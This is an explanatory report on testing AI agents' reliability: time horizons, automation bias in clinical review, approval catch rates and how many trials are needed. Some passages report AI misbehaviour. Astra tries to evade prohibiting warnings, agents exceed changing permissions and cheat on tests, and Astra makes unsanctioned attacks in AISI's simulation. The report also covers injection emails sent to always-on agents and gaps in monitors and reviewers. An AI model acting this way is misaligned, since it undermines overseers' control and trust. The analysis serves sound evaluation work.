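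Shared causes can make a long job safer than the formula predicts. If an agent fails at every step for 1% of patients and at no step for the others, it completes 100 steps correctly for 99% of patients. Shared causes can also make a single failure worse. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record may carry out every later step correctly, but for the wrong patient. The hospital therefore has to test whole renewals, from the request to the pharmacy, because it can't calculate their reliability from a score for single steps.

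### What accuracy leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency score appeared earlier, used 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs reach the same result, take the same actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
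| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its right answers from its wrong ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The individual measures are more useful than the overall reliability score for deciding whether a model that gives advice can also be allowed to act.

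Some models lost much more accuracy than others when requests were reworded. The score is accuracy on the reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that gets 90% of the originals and 81% of the reworded ones right scores 0.9. A clerk who gets an odd answer from the agent can rephrase the question, but an agent that deals with customers directly has to handle whatever wording they use.

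The agents also tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. The order matters a great deal if the agent sometimes pays a refund before checking the customer's identity, but hardly at all for advice, since the clerk sees only the recommendation.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 90% confidence on every request and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, and the shop still can't tell which requests to send to a clerk. The agent also has to report lower confidence when it is wrong. Recent models have improved at this on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

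Upgrading to a larger model doesn't reliably improve consistency. Smaller models were often as consistent or more so, perhaps because larger ones have more ways to do the same task. Safety results looked better, as the newest models broke fewer rules and most violations were of low or moderate severity. However, a language model judged the violations, so the counts include its mistakes.

Results on current models also show a gap between test scores and performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model at the top of the index will do real work to a professional standard.

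Part of the gap may come from what tests can check automatically. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Renewing an apixaban prescription involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether the dose suits the patient's weight, but deciding whether two recent falls make the drug too risky takes judgement. A high score on dose checks is weak evidence of how well a model would make that decision.

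### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which an agent is likely to succeed at a given rate. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR fits a curve to each agent's results on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then reads off the length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures that METR's data file contained in October 2026:

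| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of task a model can complete, called its horizon, by a factor of between four and ten. It can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true order may be different, but a buyer who needs 80% shouldn't choose by the 50% figures.

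Neither figure is close to what an acting use may need. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For the early Mythos Preview, the two figures in the table imply a horizon of about 3 minutes at 99% success and 12 seconds at 99.9%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 0.4 seconds at 99.9%, shorter than any useful task.

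These last figures come from extrapolating the curve far beyond the data, so they aren't a sound basis for setting a limit. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, so the longer tasks METR added in November don't help. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If one task in 100 has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the ones it publishes, but that growth rate isn't enough to work out the 99% horizon itself.

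The shape of METR's curve is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. A hospital that gave an agent three-minute jobs instead of half-hour ones might therefore gain little reliability, whereas METR's curve predicts a large gain.

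The human times are uncertain. METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's figures are a better guide to progress than to how long an agent can safely work alone.

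Some agents also cheat on tests. According to Metavert, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure robust. When an agent will act rather than advise, cheating has to count as failure, because an agent that games a test could also record a safety check it never did.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark horizons with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the exact ratios mean little. Even if the true gap were a tenth as large, an agent with a benchmark horizon of three hours would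 be suited to less than an hour of real work.

### The same model in Codex and dots

The closest direct comparison is in an appendix added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI tested Astra in two harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. One was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The other was dots, a set of always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser, work within a time budget, delegate to other agents and follow up by email, text message and Slack. The test compares an agent that people mostly use for one job at a time with one that keeps going and looks for things to do. Both products act, so it doesn't compare advice with action.

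On simulated workplace tasks, Astra's behaviour was severely misaligned in 0.84% of dots runs, slightly less often than in Codex. OpenAI chose cases that were likely to go wrong, so the rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal use. The two products also had different rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, and the dots harness gave those rules higher priority. Persistence may have done no harm, or the new rules may have offset its harm. Which of these is true matters to a company that builds its own always-on agent on Astra, because it will write its own rules, but not to a customer who uses dots as sold.

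OpenAI also varied how much simulated time the model had, from four minutes to a year. Astra never completed an action that an automatic reviewer had blocked, however much time it had. When a warning prohibited an action, Astra tried to get round the warning in 17.2% of runs with four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a year. Both rates are concerning, but having more time didn't seem to make this behaviour worse. However, Astra also used less of the time in the one-year runs, so it may have been trying less hard.

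Giving the agent more tasks had a clearer effect. In another test, a dot did a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same workspace. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it, so it had to work out the limits from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found moderate violations of those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. Typical violations were carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. OpenAI found no severe violations.

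If each block of five tasks added an independent 8.6% chance of a violation, ten tasks would carry a 16.5% chance. The observed 19.7% is a little higher, which may be chance or a sign that leftover information makes later mistakes more likely. At an independent 8.6% per block, 50 tasks in one workspace would produce a violation about 59% of the time, though OpenAI didn't test sequences that long. A shop could avoid much of the problem by giving the agent a fresh workspace for each customer, but the agent would then lose information that could be useful later.

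Clear instructions worked much better than hints. When OpenAI changed the situation during a task, dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the user's permission explicitly changed. In the four cases dots got wrong, the limits were somewhat ambiguous. A hospital that withdraws the agent's authority to renew a drug should therefore tell the agent directly, and preferably also block the order in the pharmacy system.

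Always-on agents also read more material from strangers. In 100 runs, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails. Of these, 16,600 tried to trick the agent into leaking information, forwarding mail or diverting payments, and none succeeded. Emails in the same run aren't independent trials, which limits how low a failure rate this result can establish. Human testers found weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive information and how it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some scenarios. It acknowledges that vulnerabilities remain but says attackers would usually need elaborate preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

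OpenAI treats dots as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry because Astra, the underlying model, has those ratings. This is safe for cybersecurity, where Critical is already the top level. For biology, the rating holds only if a cloud computer, more time and helper agents don't raise the model to Critical. Astra fell short on all four tests for Critical biology, scoring at most 0.45 on one where 0.75 would have been a warning sign. That gap is large enough to make reusing the rating reasonable. If Astra had scored 0.73, OpenAI should have repeated the test with the dots tools.

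OpenAI did retest the filters against misuse. In both dots and Codex, the filters blocked 92% of attempts to develop attacks or probe systems. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex. OpenAI also rewrote the instructions for the automatic reviewer, a separate model that can block an agent's actions, and tested it on invented cases in which a dot did something forbidden. The reviewer was weakest when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is also when dots made most of their mistakes. The reviewer is therefore likely to catch a smaller share of the errors dots actually make than of forbidden actions in general.

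### What to test again

The low rate of severe misbehaviour and the block rates of the filters held up in dots, though OpenAI had adapted the confirmation rules first. Results on single tasks were a poor guide to how well the agent would keep within its limits over a long series of them. What a company has to retest depends on what the model gains:

| Change | Earlier results that still help | What to test again |
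|---|---|---|
| New tools | Accuracy on the same inputs, and dangerous abilities as a minimum | Wrong or repeated actions, recovery from faults, attacks through the new inputs, and any danger rating the tools could raise |
| More time or more tasks | Results on single tasks | Whole sequences at the greatest length allowed, with permissions that change along the way |
| Wider permissions | How often the model's judgement is wrong | The worst possible outcome, unclear instructions, and the catch rate of whatever blocks bad actions |

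Bad test results carry over from advice to action more reliably than good ones. Suppose the hospital will accept one harmful error in 1,000 automatic renewals, and as an adviser the model wrongly recommends continuing apixaban in 2% of cases. Letting the model send orders won't improve its judgement, so the hospital can reject the plan without another test. The exception is when the agent has a new tool that supplies information the adviser lacked, such as a missing kidney test. The agent may then make better decisions, but the hospital has to measure the improvement before counting on it. If the model's advice is wrong in only one case in 5,000, the hospital still has to find out how often the agent renews the wrong prescription, sends an order twice or relies on an old blood test when a newer one is available.

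The hospital also needs the model's original recommendations from the advisory year, including the ones doctors overruled. Counts of patients who came to harm measure the model and the doctors together, and the doctors' corrections will disappear once the model acts alone. The hospital can then run the agent on a copy of the pharmacy system, where orders reach nobody, and compare complete renewals with what a careful pharmacist would have done.

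## How much credit human review deserves

As long as the hospital's model only gives advice, doctors stop some of its mistakes before they reach a patient. Schemes that treat advice more lightly than action depend on this, although the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review doesn't require anyone to count the mistakes stopped. In experiments, the share of mistakes caught has ranged from about 5% to about 89%.

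### What a reviewer needs

Utah's draft law calls for reviewers to have enough time, enough information and the authority to refuse. A doctor who checks an apixaban recommendation also needs enough knowledge to reach the right answer without the model, and some of the information has to come from outside the model. If the model overlooks a kidney test and the doctor reads only the model's summary, the summary won't show the mistake.

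A refusal also has to come early enough to matter. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, designed to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. Penda first considered running the tool when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable taking them back, so Penda moved the warnings earlier.

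Finally, the reviewer has to be able to see the error. If the model misreads a patient's weight, the wrong dose can still look normal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

Strength in one of these areas doesn't make up for a gap in another. An expert with plenty of time will still miss the kidney test if they can't see the patient's record.

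### When the advice is wrong

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which didn't exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

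*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when an AI suggested the wrong rating, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct one in fewer than half of cases, and inexperienced radiologists did so in a fifth. These figures may not carry over to practice, because the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases and a real product should be wrong less often. But rarer errors could make reviewers trust the product even more.

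Three later studies tested other reviewers:

- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases.
- Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, with either a sound or a misleading estimate of the cancer risk.
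- *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

The table gives the share of correct answers. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Reviewers | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% | – |
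| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% | – |
| AI-trained physicians, first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | about 62% | – |
| Early-stage residents, next step for breast cases | 77.3% | 45.3% | – |
| Advanced residents, next step for breast cases | 90.7% | 89.3% | – |
| Inexperienced readers, scans with a false alarm | – | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Very experienced readers, scans with a false alarm | – | 63.3% | 63.3% |

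The 62% is an estimate. The physicians who received flawed advice were right in 76.1% of cases overall, but the advice was flawed in only three of the six cases. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The figure for physicians who read the flawed advice is probably lower, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

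Experience helped in every study that compared experience levels. The advanced residents did best, but their task may have been easier than real review because the misleading risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones, and a smaller error would be harder to notice. Even this group fell just short of 90%. ISO 26262 gives drivers' ability to prevent an accident its worst rating when it falls below that level.

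In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. The lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help. When a language model explained the AI's answer, correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. Without an explanation, the changes were 8.6 and 14.6 points. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

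Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, but their accuracy had little room to fall. The task was hard, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor can resist wrong advice and still not know the right answer. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but doctors using it were right only about a third of the time, so they must also have failed to follow a lot of correct advice.

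The form of a model's advice also affects how often reviewers catch its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases, either without help or with GPT-4's output as a single answer, step-by-step reasoning or a list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single answer or step-by-step reasoning followed it in 25–31% of cases, while those who saw the list followed its wrong first choice in 63–80%. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, but the other two formats made no clear difference. Explanations seem to help experts judge a model but make lay people easier to mislead. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and a newer one's mistakes may be harder to spot.

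Reviewers also defer more when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues studied doctors who saw language-model explanations. Showing the AI's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right, though average accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis but late ones hardly helped. Asking doctors to commit to an answer first may therefore reduce the benefit of the advice, but it is the better choice if their main job is to catch the model's errors.

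### Evidence that people and AI do better together

Penda's tool reverses the usual arrangement by having the AI check the clinician. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits in 2025, about half of them with clinicians who had the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and helped write it.

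The study shows that a compulsory warning achieves little by itself, though it doesn't measure how well clinicians catch a model's errors. Clinicians had to acknowledge each red alert before they could continue. At first, 35–40% of their visits still ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for clinicians whose alerts Penda recorded but didn't show. The share fell to 20% after Penda made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Some of the remaining alerts were probably wrong, since the physicians found a treatment error in only 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment.

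*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a language model with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The model improved clinicians' notes and decisions, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but it did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures may have been too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit.

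Some evidence also suggests that doctors in ordinary practice don't simply copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish notes by specialists who had its help from notes by those who didn't. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many wrong assessments the specialists would have caught.

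Reviewers can also make the result worse. In Xu and colleagues' lay group, the AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases (83%), but people who used it were right only 76% of the time, so they must have overruled correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Review can still be worth having if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection, as with apixaban, but the calculation should include the harm from rejecting good outputs.

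### Approving what an agent does

Someone who supervises a software agent may have to make dozens of decisions an hour. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. In February, Anthropic published a study of how people used it. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40%.

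Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, adds that part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Neither trend shows what share of the agent's mistakes users caught, because the figures don't include how many it made.

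Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands before it replaced most permission requests with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

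The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

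Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but a plan also shows the user a whole decision, and there are fewer plans than commands to review. A shop might get better review by asking the clerk to approve a complete refund, with the order record shown, than by asking the clerk to approve every click.

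### What a lower catch rate costs

Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases and its owner can accept one uncaught error per 1,000 outputs. The owner can work out the highest acceptable error rate by dividing that limit by the share of errors that reviewers miss:

| Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 90% | 2 | 1% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.2% |
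| 13.6% | 17 | 0.12% |
| 0% | 20 | 0.1% |

If reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 90%, five times as many get through, so the system's error rate must be one-fifth as high to keep the harm the same. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the system has to be almost as accurate as it would need to be with no reviewer.

Small differences in reviewers' catch rate matter most when the rate is very high. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of uncaught errors, while a fall from 14% to 13% hardly changes it. Anyone who claims a catch rate of 99% therefore needs particularly strong evidence.

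### Why two checks don't simply multiply

Two checks can fail on the same cases, just as two copies of a model can. The share of errors that get past both is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. That second rate is often higher than the second check's usual miss rate, and equals it only if the checks fail independently.

Anthropic's counts show how large the effect can be. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had caught 13.6% of those, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped only six. Together, the two checks would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the 937 the automated check blocked alone.

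Reviewers' failures can be correlated even if the reviewers never influence each other. Suppose 80% of a model's errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while each reviewer catches half of the subtle ones. Each reviewer then catches 90% of all errors. But everything the first reviewer misses is subtle, so the second catches only half of it, and 5% of errors get past both. If their failures were independent, only 1% would get past both.

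A second check helps most if it works differently from the first. If the first reviewer reads the model's summary, the second should read the patient's record, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. A third person reading the same summary would add much less.

### Measuring the catch rate

An organisation should give review no credit until it has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch. It can do this by planting errors in their normal work:

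1. Collect mistakes that the system has really made, including subtle and serious ones, and plant them among its ordinary outputs. A test made up of obvious mistakes would give too high a catch rate.
2. Keep the usual reviewers, screens and workload, and include the ends of long shifts. Tell staff that the test includes planted errors but not where they are.
3. Make sure a missed error can't hurt anyone. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving a dangerous command never ran it. A hospital could have its pharmacy system hold every planted renewal.
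4. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer stopped it in time. Count the correct outputs that reviewers rejected as well.
5. Use a cautious estimate. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. With 90 out of 100, it could be as low as 84%. The lower figure is the one to use when setting the system's error rate.
6. Measure again at regular intervals, and whenever the model, the screen, the staff or the workload changes.

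The planted errors have to be rare, because reviewers who find a mistake in every third case will probably stay more alert than those who find one in a hundred. This makes the test slow. At one planted error per 100 outputs, a shop with 1,000 refund requests a month would need ten months to plant 100 errors. It could start with a smaller test and a lower estimate, then raise it as results come in.

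An average can also hide weak reviewers. At Penda, most clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching, but those who had left the most began leaving more again towards the end of the study. A hospital with enough data should look at each reviewer separately, and at the most serious errors separately from the rest.

Upgrading to a better model is also a reason to measure reviewers' catch rate again. If the new model makes a fifth as many errors, but they are subtle enough that reviewers catch only 50% of them instead of 90%, just as many errors reach patients as before.

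## Testing whether a system meets its target

Once an organisation has set a tolerable failure rate and measured how many errors its reviewers catch, it knows how often the system itself can be wrong. It then has to test enough cases to tell whether the system meets that target. A short test can easily mislead. For example, a refund agent that gets one request in 200 wrong will handle 100 requests without a mistake about 60% of the time.

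### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, and the trials represent real use. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

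| Target failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours | 470 million hours |

The last row is the rate that a SIL 4 safety function must be below. Its 300 million hours is about 34,000 years. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

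A system that only just meets its target will usually fail the test. If the target is one failure in 1,000 and the test requires 3,000 trials without a failure, a system with exactly that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing. A system with a third of that rate has a 37% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. Systems that do better than the target are more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures.

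The refund shop could bear $1,000 of harm a month, which meant an error rate of at most 0.05% on 1,000 automatic payments a month. Confirming that rate takes 6,000 requests without an error, or six months of business. If the shop grows tenfold, the limit drops to 0.005% and the test needs 60,000 requests, which still takes six months. The shop can test faster by replaying old requests on a copy of its payment system, if it knows the right answers.

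### Targets that testing can't reach

Very strict targets can take too long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

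They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the testers could wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove independence but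 can't establish it at such low rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by calculating how likely a system that has not failed in testing is to keep working without failure. If testers initially consider every failure rate equally likely, the chance of m more failure-free trials after n failure-free ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 failure-free trials, the chance of another 3,000 is only about 50%, and the chance of no failures stays at 95% or higher for only about 150 more uses. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

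Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against their flight target would take about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They rule this out for flight controls because those receive ten or more inputs a second.

Many AI systems can be run on past cases much faster than new cases arise in use. A patient may need a prescription renewed four times a year, while a computer can replay thousands of old renewals in a day. The bottleneck is deciding whether each answer is right. If a pharmacist needs five minutes per case, checking 30,000 renewals takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

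### Using other evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Suppose engineers have good design reasons to be 90% sure that a serious failure is practically impossible, but see a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability of that flaw falls to about 0.6%. But if the flaw would cause only one failure in 100,000 uses, the same trials lower its probability from 10% to only 9.7%. The trials are good evidence against common failures, but confidence that rare ones are absent still comes almost entirely from the design argument.

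Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts but doubted that anyone could justify beliefs strong enough for the strictest targets. This is harder for a neural network, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Engineers can still make a strong design argument about the ordinary code around it, such as the few lines that enforce a refund limit.

Operating history can also supply far more hours of evidence than a laboratory, if future inputs will resemble past ones and users report the failures. Ten thousand agents running continuously would accumulate 300 million hours in about three and a half years. But AI models don't stay the same for that long. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later. Collecting 300 million hours in 75 days would take about 170,000 agents.

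Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and an organisation that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right for AI too. Developers can readily test for a target of one failure in 1,000, and that test is worth doing even though they can't prove a rate of one in a billion.

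### What the dots counts support

The tests of dots, the always-on agents OpenAI runs on Astra, are large enough to be useful but support weaker claims than their headline results suggest. The table's first row gives a 95% range, and the other rows give 95% upper limits.

| Test | Result | Failure rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| The situation changes during a task | 45 of 49 correct | 3% to 19% |
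| The user's permission explicitly changes | 17 of 17 correct | Up to 16% |
| Notifications encourage a wrong action | No failures in 151 tasks | Up to 2% |
| An attacker keeps refining an email | No successes in 2,638 attempts | Up to 0.11% or 3% |

In the first row, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. The second row comes from a subset of the same test. Its perfect score is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in six.

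The last row has two limits because the attempts came in 100 chains. In each chain, OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, repeatedly revised one email using the agent's earlier responses. If all 2,638 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.11% per attempt. If the attempts in each chain always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the limit would be about 3%.

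The right limit is probably between 0.11% and 3%. A common adjustment divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per chain and r is the correlation between them. Here m is about 26, so a correlation of 0.1 would make the test equivalent to about 750 independent attempts, which gives a limit of 0.4%. But nobody can estimate the correlation from a test with no successes. A company worried about persistent attackers should use 3% whatever the correlation, because even if attempts are independent and each has a 0.11% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 26 succeeds is about 3%.

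Even large tests can leave a lot of uncertainty if failures are rare. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 53% reduction, but if the tasks are independent, the true reduction could be between about 30% and 70%.

### What breaks the calculation

All these limits assume that the tests resemble real use. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked systems outside its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation, a hard cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in that simulation.

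According to OpenAI, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Repeating OpenAI's test thousands more times would not have revealed the problem.

Repeated prompts cause the same problem as the email chains. If a shop tests 100 refund requests 30 times each, it has 3,000 results but only 100 different requests. It may learn a lot about how consistent the agent is, but it can't rule out a fault that affects up to 3% of requests.

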